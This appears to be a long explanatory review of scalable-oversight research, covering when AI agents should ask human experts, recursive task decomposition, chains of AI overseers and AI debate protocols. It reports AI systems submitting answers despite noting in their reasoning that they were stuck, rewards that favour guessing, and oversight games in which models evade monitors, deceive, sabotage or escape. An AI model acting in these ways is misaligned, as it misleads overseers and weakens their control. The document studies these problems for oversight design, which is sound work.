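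Google DeepMind has run the most detailed experiment on this kind of routing. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes the design as a form of sandwiching, in which the AI was a better fact-checker than ordinary raters but a worse one than the experts who supplied the ground truth. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The AI fact-checker had to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, was accurate. It broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out evidence and gave a verdict, and it did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. This confidence was fairly well calibrated.

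The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences. Individual raters recruited online were right 75.1 per cent of the time, or 80.6 per cent when several raters voted on each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the raters' votes 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3 per cent overall. The raters improved the result, despite being less accurate than the AI overall, because their accuracy fell less on the sentences where the AI had low confidence.

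The gain was about 30 extra correct sentences, and raters had given each of the 280 sentences about 5.5 ratings. At their average pace, that is around 60 hours of work, or two hours for every extra correct sentence. By the escalation rule, this is justified only if preventing an error is worth more than two hours of a rater's time. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same data on which they measured the result, so the gain might be smaller on a new set of sentences.

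In a second round, different groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's work. Showing raters only the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. When the AI's verdict was right, they scored 79.3 per cent with this help and 71.3 per cent without it. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters.

Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with either its confidence or its evidence and reasoning. Those who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning scored about 85 per cent when the AI was right, the best result of any group, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments, as in a short debate, neither helped nor hurt. This is weak evidence about debate in general, because the model wasn't trained to argue both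 sides and there was so much text that raters may have ignored it.

Combining the AI's verdicts with votes from raters who had seen the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. But the researchers had opened that round to people from all the earlier ones, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A later round supports this explanation. By then, individual raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

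Consultants should already judge better than practised online raters, so the AI's evidence may help them little, and seeing its verdict could make their judgments worse. A law firm could start by giving a partner the clause and the documents the AI found, and withholding the AI's conclusion until she has reached her own.

### How often agents ask

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. Of the times it stopped itself, 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches, 13 per cent to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12 per cent to ask for passwords or other access, and 11 per cent to ask for approval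 before acting.

These figures show that the agent asks more when tasks are harder, but not whether it asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary. Claude classified the sessions, and product features could also affect how often it stops. The data on user interruptions suggest that it also fails to ask some useful questions. People's most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. A good question would presumably have prevented some of these interruptions.

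Experienced users let the coding agent run without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The pattern may not hold in other fields, because people can test code much more easily than a contract.

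*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gives a harsher picture. It contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five essential pieces of information removed or obscured. For example, a database task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a stop had to be. The agents could question a language model playing a human, which gave the missing information only when asked a relevant question.

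When given all the information, the four leading models solved between 86 and 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, the best model solved under 40 per cent of them, and none solved more than about 12 per cent of the programming tasks. These scores are low partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent with an 80 per cent chance of filling each of four gaps would fill all four only 41 per cent of the time. But most of the models found far fewer than 80 per cent of the gaps. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex found 14 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6, the best, found 61 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all four.

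The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Claude often did, and in 45 per cent of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better confidence score would help with the first problem, but the second requires changing what the agent does when it is unsure. An agent can also give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests whether coding agents persist when they already have enough evidence that something outside their control is blocking them, and whether they hand over problems they could still have solved.

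### Rewarding the right questions

A producer can easily learn from training not to ask the experts. If it earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a question, it maximises its score by always guessing, even with a 1 per cent chance of being right. Trinh and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks have this flaw, because a lucky guess scores as well as an answer based on a sensible question.

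Penalising errors can make a producer ask too many questions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a question still loses none, the producer does better by guessing only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. With a penalty of 99 points, the threshold rises to 99 per cent, so a producer that is 95 per cent sure of every answer would ask about all of them. The solution is to penalise questions as well as errors. If the penalty is *L* for a wrong answer and *C* + *eL* for a question, as in the escalation rule, the choice with the lowest expected penalty for the producer also has the lowest expected cost for the organisation.

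This works only if somebody finds the silent failures. Training that penalizes only known errors can reward answers that merely look right. Random audits also help. If they catch one silent failure in twenty, the penalty for each one caught would have to be twenty times as large to have the same average effect as catching them all.

Trinh and colleagues tested a reward that gave a model 0.3 points for each question that uncovered a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also earned a reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something general about when to ask.

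The size of the penalty determines how much of the expert's time the producer will use. With a gain of 0.3 and a loss of 0.1, a question is worth asking if it has more than a one in four chance of being relevant, and the reward at the end lowers that threshold further. Such a low threshold may be fine when a language model plays the human. A law firm might want at least half of the questions its partners receive to be useful, which would require a penalty at least as large as the gain. The firm would also need a substitute for the benchmark's list of missing facts, which exists only because the researchers removed the facts themselves. It could start with corrections that partners have tagged as missed escalations.

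### Several agents with one expert

Even a producer with good judgment can't tell whether its question should get the expert's next free hour, because that depends on what the other producers need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the person all the agents share, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the missing information.

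Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the answer is in the records, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success. After one failure, the next search has about a 17 per cent chance, and after two, 10 per cent, because each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there. At some point the agent should stop searching and ask an expert. An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can do that work while it waits. If it finds the answer in the meantime, it can withdraw the question.

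Wang and colleagues prove that no method of ranking questions one agent at a time is always optimal. For example, suppose an expert answers one question an hour. Agent A has two hours of other work to do, and each hour until it finishes costs the company $3. Agent B can do nothing until it has an answer, at a cost of $1 an hour. The expert should answer B first, because A will be busy for two hours anyway. Now add agent C, in exactly the same position as A. If the expert still starts with B, either A or C has to wait until the third hour for an answer, and the total cost is $16. Answering A and C first and B last costs $15. Whether B should go before A therefore depends on whether C is also waiting.

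Finding the exact best order becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it came within 0.07 per cent of the lowest possible cost on average, and cost 18 to 31 per cent less than three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the system has the correct odds of each search succeeding. An organisation would have to estimate those odds from its own records and allow for its experts' mistakes.

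## Splitting a task into questions an expert can answer

Sending the right question to an expert helps only if she can answer it. "Is this 400-page outsourcing agreement safe to sign?" is too much for one lawyer in an afternoon, and parts of it may lie outside her field. Recursive decomposition breaks the question into smaller ones, such as whether any clause overrides the liability cap. Researchers developed the idea mostly to teach a model to do work that no person could check as a whole.

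### Humans consulting copies of themselves

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described an idealised version that he called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and may ask a machine sub-questions. The machine answers each one exactly as she would if she could consult the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies. Each copy only has to split a question up or combine a few answers.

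The number of human answers grows quickly with depth. With three sub-questions per question and four levels below the top one, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions, each answered by a copy of the person. With ten sub-questions per question, it has 11,111. HCH has no limit on depth, so nobody could run it with real people. Christiano meant it as a precise definition of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection, and proposed practical versions in which a model predicts the person's answers. He did not know whether these versions would be as capable as the model making the predictions.

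### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method. In its central step, a human answers a question with access to a model *M*. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this procedure Amp(*M*). The model learns to imitate Amp(*M*), which makes it a better assistant. The human can then give better answers with its help, and the model learns to imitate those in turn.

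The 2018 version has four parts, which run at the same time:

1. The human takes a question, puts a few sub-questions to the model and uses its replies to answer the original question.
2. A second model studies records of her work and learns to predict which sub-questions she asks and how she combines the replies.
3. This second model takes her place and, with help from the first model, answers a much larger number of questions.
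4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without any sub-questions.

At the start, the first model's replies are random, so the human correctly answers only the questions she could answer unaided. The model learns those answers, and its replies then help her answer slightly harder questions, which it also learns to answer. She answers only enough questions for the second model to learn her method.

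Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems. In one, the model receives a list that gives the next position to jump to from each of 64 positions, and must work out where a series of jumps ends. A short program played the part of the human. To find the position after 40 jumps, it would ask where 20 jumps lead, then where 20 more lead from there. The program handled between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, while a model that learned from correct answers alone needed tens of millions of examples. Accuracy was slightly lower on problems that needed more levels of splitting, because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers at the level below.

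The experiment shows that the training can work when a good way of splitting the problem already exists. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show whether people can split real questions. 24,000 queries would take a person 400 hours at a minute each, and the researchers expect realistic tasks to need far more.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a scheme in which the human judges results instead of answering questions. A *reward model* learns from her judgments and then scores the system's attempts during training, so she needs to judge only some of them. When the results become too hard for her to judge, she gets help from assistants she trained earlier in the same way on easier tasks.

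Their example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel to give it one score takes too long for a human evaluator. Instead, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and she would use their reports to score the book. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so she can train the assistants first. With each round, the assistants do a larger share of the evaluation.

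The scheme assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since judging a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to judge than to write. The assistants must also cover every aspect of the work that matters. If none of them checks whether the plot is consistent, the author system can write an inconsistent one without losing any points. One remedy Leike and colleagues propose is to have one assistant suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for what that division leaves out.

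### Film reviews and books

Ought (2020), a non-profit research group, tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only a small piece of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims, and the sub-claims with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each of the other participants then saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed.

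Ought tested the method on 49 arguments of about four steps each, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. At the best settings, the method accepted 10 true claims and 1 false one, so 91 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Participants who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. But Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and with another reasonable choice, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. People's estimates for the same step varied widely, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined them.

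The process also took about 32 judgments per claim to assess a review that one person could read in a few minutes. It accepted 10 of 24 true claims, about the rate expected if an argument had four sound steps and each had about an 81 per cent chance of passing. With the same chance per step, a sound 20-step argument would pass less than 2 per cent of the time. Ought hoped that deeper trees would do better because each step would be simpler. To match the acceptance rate seen here, each sound step in a 20-step argument would have to pass about 96 per cent of the time.

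OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The model could read only about 1,500 words at once, and the books averaged more than 100,000. A simple algorithm cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained.

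The human labelers worked on one point in this tree at a time, either writing a summary of the text in front of them or choosing the better of two. They judged a summary only against its immediate input, which higher up the tree was a set of summaries, so they never had to read the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than fifty times as much per example. A model trained only on labels from the opening of each book, usually 10 to 13 passages and one summary that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on all parts of the tree.

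For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, but on average they were clearly worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because mistakes from every level ended up in the final text. For example, when the model was given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, it summarised this as a proposal of marriage.

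Keeping the tree lets a reader who doubts the proposal trace it back to the original passage. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the task split, but a person checking their summaries still does.

### How errors add up

The tree with three branches at each of four levels ends in 3⁴ = 81 *leaf questions*, the ones that somebody answers directly. If each answer has a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 81 are right is

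0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

or 44 per cent. Somebody also has to combine the answers at the 40 questions above the leaves. If each of those steps is 99 per cent reliable as well, everything is right in only 30 per cent of trees.

How much this matters depends on the top question. If the question is whether every supplier agreement has a liability cap, one wrong leaf can reverse the answer. If it is roughly how many agreements lack one, a wrong leaf changes the count by one. If one leaf error in ten makes the final answer wrong, 92 per cent of the final answers are right, leaving aside mistakes in combining the leaves.

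Splitting also creates work for the consultant. If an AI producer settles 90 per cent of the leaf questions and escalates the rest, she receives about eight questions per tree. If she can answer ten a day, she could support little more than one tree a day. Debate reduces the load by having the judge check only one path through the tree.

Asking several people each question can reduce errors. If three people answer every leaf question and the majority decides, the error rate per question falls from 1 per cent to 0.03 per cent, and all 81 answers are right in about 98 per cent of trees. This takes 243 answers instead of 81, and it requires the three people to make different mistakes. If half of the errors are ones that all three would make, all 81 answers are right in only 66 per cent of trees, and asking more people hardly helps.

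Checking the combined results partway up the tree can take less work. Suppose a reviewer examines each group of three leaf answers and corrects 90 per cent of the groups that contain a mistake, without introducing mistakes into the others. With 27 checks, all the leaves are right in 92 per cent of trees. Nine checks one level higher would achieve the same result if the reviewer still corrected 90 per cent of the faulty groups. But each group would contain nine answers, so she would probably need more time or miss more mistakes.

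The kind of feedback people give affects which decisions they have to check. Yan and Lipton (2024) analysed a system that makes both high-level and low-level decisions, supervised by people who can judge only outputs below a certain size, in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. When people give numerical scores, their feedback on the small pieces is enough for the system's average shortfall to shrink towards zero. When they can only say which of two outputs is better, the system needs feedback at both levels. A lawyer who ranks alternative drafts of single clauses, rather than scoring them, would therefore also have to rank larger choices about the agreement.

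None of this settles whether errors grow from one generation of assistants to the next, which Leike and colleagues left as an open question. They suggested using groups of assistants, or training some to look for the others' mistakes, so that small errors shrink.

### Tasks that do not split

Some tasks may not divide into questions that people can answer separately. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, but together they form a main theme. Ought's participants had similar trouble. One review described a group of activists as "kids" and "brats", which made it easy to believe they were in high school. Remarks scattered through the review showed they were older, but no short quotation was enough to show this.

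Contracts have the same problem. An agreement might cap liability in clause 12, define "losses" broadly in clause 1 and include an indemnity in a schedule that applies despite any other provision. A reader who saw only one of these might find it acceptable, but together they could expose the company to unlimited loss. Splitting the review by question instead of by clause can reveal the problem, but only if somebody thinks to ask which provisions override the cap.

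Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be good. If ten copies of a model together do only 10 per cent better than one, they still produce better answers for the model to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, each building on what came before. The finished model doesn't have to follow the split, because it learns from the final answers and may find its own way to treat the problem as a whole. They add that human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting incentives, which copies of a model would not have.

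Another reply is that one person who spends years on a problem also works through smaller questions one at a time, so splitting alone can't be the obstacle. That is true, but she remembers what she has already understood, while a new helper has only the context included in the question. The disagreement is largely about how much of that understanding people can pass on in writing. The errors about the activists and the marriage proposal both happened because the person or model never received the relevant context.

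An inefficient split is also harder to justify when the system is in use than during training. A company pays for the extra work once when it trains a model, but if it uses ten workers to get a 10 per cent improvement on live contracts, it pays for all ten on every contract.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

When a task cannot be split, an organisation may still be able to divide the judgment among its experts. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider questions that no single expert can answer, such as which kind of disease a patient has. A cardiologist may not know which disease it is but may be able to rule out heart disease.

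Their method needs a multiple-choice question with one specialist for each of the *K* options. For each case, the organisation picks a specialist at random and asks whether her option is correct. If she says yes, the organisation has the answer. If she says no, it has ruled out one wrong answer, and many such rejections are enough to estimate how accurate an AI system is. When the system is right, it never picks the rejected option. When it is wrong, it picks that option with a chance of 1/(*K* − 1), because the random choice of specialist makes every wrong option equally likely to be the rejected one. So if *q* is the share of cases in which the system avoids the rejected option, its accuracy *A* is

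*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a system that avoids the rejected option 95 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

A rejection gives the organisation less information than a correct answer does. For a system with accuracy *A* on questions with *K* options, an equally precise estimate needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* rejections for every correct answer the organisation would otherwise have used. That is 3.5 rejections if the system is right 80 per cent of the time on four options, and 71 if it is right 20 per cent of the time on 16 options. In tests on summaries of medical papers, rejections gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8 per cent, close to the 70.4 per cent from ordinary labels. Rejections were less reliable on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where they gave about 11 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 16 points,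 and ordinary labels gave 19 per cent. Combining both kinds of label gave more stable estimates.

Yin and colleagues also used estimates from rejections to guide an automatic search for better AI workflows. The resulting workflows beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, although the researchers tried two ways of scoring and reported the better one.

In these tests, the researchers generated the rejections from answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. An error of one percentage point in *q* shifts the estimated accuracy by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16.

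Choosing a specialist at random suits the goal of measuring the system's overall accuracy. To decide a single case, it would be better to ask the specialist in the option the AI chose. If she rejects that option, the AI is wrong, whereas a rejection from a random specialist usually doesn't settle whether the AI is right.

### Chains of overseers

The assistants in recursive reward modelling form a chain, each helping to supervise a more capable successor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed at every step of such a chain. In their version, a trusted AI system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. If a human expert took part, she would normally supervise the weakest system.

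They treat each act of oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to evade it, and use Elo ratings, the system by which chess players are ranked. If the overseer has rating *E*ᴳ and its opponent *E*ᴴ, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50 per cent chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

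Every model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, and two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as evader. The researchers assume that the game ratings stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once further ability brings no advantage. They estimated the lines by having many language models play one another.

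In the debate game, the overseer was a judge model that could not see the source text. Models with higher general ratings were better judges but not more successful debaters, which is encouraging for oversight. But when the strongest system was 400 points above the first overseer in general rating, the estimated success rate was only 51.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In three other games, overseers had to catch deception, catch sabotage or prevent an escape. Their estimated success rates at the same gap were between 9 and 14 per cent, but these are not directly comparable with the debate figure because guessing almost never wins those games.

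These estimates already assume the best number of levels. Adding levels makes the gap at each one smaller, but the chain works only if every level does. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point lead in the game over an opponent of the same general ability, that both improve point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 800 points above the first overseer:

| Levels | Overseer's lead at each level | Each level succeeds | All levels succeed |
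|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Four levels are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues prove that if the overseer has no lead over an equally capable opponent, one level is best, because extra levels only add chances to fail. If the overseer's lead is very large, the best number of levels approaches one for every 174 points of the gap in general ability. In games such as debate, where overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do, the best number of levels rises as the gap grows.

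The researchers tested only single levels and calculated the results for whole chains. The calculation treats the levels as independent, although mistakes at one could make mistakes at the next more or less likely. All the players were language models, and the evaders followed instructions to deceive rather than having learned to in training. A company that wanted to use one model to check another would need its own figures. It could start by having a model plant errors in contracts and measuring how often an equally capable checker finds them. If the checker usually misses them, adding more levels is unlikely to help.

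## Using debate to narrow a dispute to one question

Debate aims to leave the judge with one easy question to answer, rather than all the easy questions that a hard one can be split into. In each round, the two AIs narrow their disagreement to a smaller part of the original question, and the judge decides only what remains. She can ignore everything the AIs agree on, as long as one of them would have objected to a mistake.

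### Halving a dispute ten times

Suppose a supplier must pay its customer a credit for every late delivery, and it has made 1,024 deliveries. Calculating the total takes 1,024 steps, one per delivery, and each step adds either a credit or nothing. One AI, the *proposer*, claims the supplier owes $412,000. A second AI, the *challenger*, claims this is too much. A lawyer who spent five minutes on each delivery would need about 85 hours to check the whole calculation.

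Instead, the proposer states its running total halfway through. If the challenger accepts that figure, the dispute must be about the second half. If the challenger rejects it, the dispute is about the first half. They then do the same with the disputed half, and so on. If the two AIs differ over delivery 700, the debate goes like this:

| Round | Proposer gives its total after delivery | Challenger | Deliveries still in dispute | Number left |
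|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | accepts | 513–1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 768 | rejects | 513–768 | 256 |
| 3 | 640 | accepts | 641–768 | 128 |
| 4 | 704 | rejects | 641–704 | 64 |
| 5 | 672 | accepts | 673–704 | 32 |
| 6 | 688 | accepts | 689–704 | 16 |
| 7 | 696 | accepts | 697–704 | 8 |
| 8 | 700 | rejects | 697–700 | 4 |
| 9 | 698 | accepts | 699–700 | 2 |
| 10 | 699 | accepts | 700 | 1 |

Delivery 700 arrived late after a dock strike. The proposer added a credit of $15,000, and the challenger argues that the contract excuses delays caused by strikes. The lawyer reads one clause and decides who is right.

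If the proposer's total is correct, the challenger can still reject figures along the way. But the proposer can keep giving correct ones, so the last step will also be correct and the challenger will lose. Longer calculations add very little work for the lawyer, who answers one question whether the calculation has a million steps (20 rounds) or a billion (30 rounds).

A lawyer who can answer ten questions a day could therefore settle ten such debates. If the challenger objects to only one contract in twenty, she could cover 200 contracts a day, whereas in the earlier decomposition example she could support little more than one tree. But each of her answers now decides a whole case. If the challenger misses an error, it becomes a silent failure because the lawyer never hears about it.

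### The PSPACE result

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum debate game. Two AIs take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.

Most questions don't come as a list of steps, but a debate can narrow them too. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply must address the point before it, so the debate narrows to whether the passport will arrive in time, and the AIs don't discuss the beaches or the weather. An AI that changes its answer partway through loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying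 is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues think should be tested.

To find out how much a debate could settle in principle, they replaced the human with a fast procedure *H* that never makes mistakes. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, which computer scientists call polynomial time. Working alone, *H* can solve only the problems in the class P. If one AI can give it a solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With two AIs taking turns, the answer to a question *q* is "yes" when

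∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1

In words, the first AI has an opening statement *x*₁ such that, whatever the second AI replies, the first has a further statement, and so on until the judge *H* accepts. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is counting the primes below a very large number. The AIs keep halving the range they disagree about until it contains a single number, and the judge checks whether that number is prime.

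The theorem assumes that both AIs play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Halving also requires each step to have a definite result. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest AI can choose outcomes that each look plausible alone but together lead to a final result that would almost never happen.

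"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with a judge model that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. This fell to 74.4 per cent if the liar did not have to name a false digit at the start, so a debate should make both sides commit to their answers. The debaters chose their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge. The results are therefore evidence about near-perfect play, which trained debaters might not achieve.

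### Treating the human as an oracle

Nobody can train a debater that has unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount. One of their examples is a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions.

The debate model represents human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without explaining how. The judge is a simple procedure that applies the rules of the debate and can query the oracle. Each of its queries represents a question to a real person. The debaters must predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, so their own queries take up no human time.

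A debate is *doubly efficient* if the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less. The paper proves three main bounds, leaving out constant factors:

| Type of debate | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, with fixed human answers | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Cross-examination, with fixed human answers | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
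| Cross-examination, with variable human answers | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

*T* is the number of steps in the full argument, *S* is the memory it needs and *l* is the length of one question to a human. For 1,024 steps, log *T* is 10, so the honest debater must do on the order of 10,000 steps of work. Within these limits, an honest debater can win even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In the third type, the honest debater wins only with a certain probability.

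In cross-examination, the proposer writes out every step and the challenger points to one it thinks is wrong. The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of each AI. A lie is harder to keep consistent if the copies can't communicate.

The third type allows for people who disagree. The proposer might estimate that 75 per cent of raters would find a clear flaw in a medical study. If the challenger disputes this, the judge asks many raters and checks whether the share is close to 75 per cent. If nobody disputes it, the AIs draw a random number to decide whether the argument continues with "flawed" or "not flawed". Each AI contributes half of the number, so neither can control the outcome.

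*K* measures how much small errors in these estimates can affect the result. If every estimate is off by at most one percentage point, the chance of a "yes" at the end changes by at most *K* points. *K* can be as large as the number of steps, but the method saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of that number. For 1,024 steps, the square root is 32.

A constant number of queries can still be very large. With *K* = 1, the figures in the published protocol require nearly 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. The proof uses those figures, but a practical version could probably use far fewer answers, since about 100 people are enough to estimate a share to within ten percentage points. The judge in this type of debate also accepts true claims only 60 per cent of the time and false ones up to 40 per cent of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 debates would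 raise the acceptance rate for true claims to about 98 per cent, but would require up to 101 times as many human answers.

The theorems also require debaters that predict human answers accurately and an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. It was an open question whether the method still works when the oracle is sometimes wrong.

Debate uses two AIs because the best-known methods for checking a single powerful AI fail when the answer depends on a black box, or oracle, such as human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to the single-AI approach and develops efficient proofs for some computations that consult an oracle.

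*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits she must read. For a computation with *m* elementary operations, she needs at most log₂ *m* + 3 bits. With 1,024 operations, that is 13 bits. She uses ten to identify the operation the challenger disputes and three to check its output against its two inputs. The paper also proves that the problems debate can settle efficiently are exactly those for which the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

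For a question of a million bits, the figure given is about 20, close to the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. The upper limit depends on the procedure that judges the debate, and would be about 43 for a procedure with a trillion operations.

These bits differ from questions to a human. A lawyer can read a delivery number without any legal judgment, but may need a page of context to answer one question about the strike clause. This result, too, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. How human judgments affect the bit count remains open, although *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) returns to the problem of designing debates that need few such judgments.

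### Flaws that nobody can find

Debaters with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains her example, a dispute over whether a number is prime. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that 8,051 is prime because it has no factors from 2 to 22, from 23 to 45, from 46 to 67 or from 68 to 89. The last part is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. With such a small number, the challenger can find the factor 83 and point to the last range.

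If the number is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, nobody knows a fast way to find them, but a quick test can show that the number isn't prime. Both AIs therefore know that one of the four ranges contains a factor, but neither knows which. The challenger can only guess, and it has to guess again each time the proposer divides a range into smaller ones. After five rounds with four ranges each, it has less than one chance in a thousand of having guessed right every time, so the dishonest proposer nearly always wins.

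The 2023 protocol avoids this problem by making the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The challenger can then look for a faulty step without dividing anything. But the proposer would have to justify every clause of a contract in advance, even those nobody questions, which loses much of the efficiency of narrowing.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper keeps the narrowing but no longer requires the second AI to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, breaks up the claim. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate works like this:

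1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains or loses points depending on whether it predicted the direction.
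5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two AIs repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, the human answers the remaining question, and the debate scores the estimator's probability against that answer.

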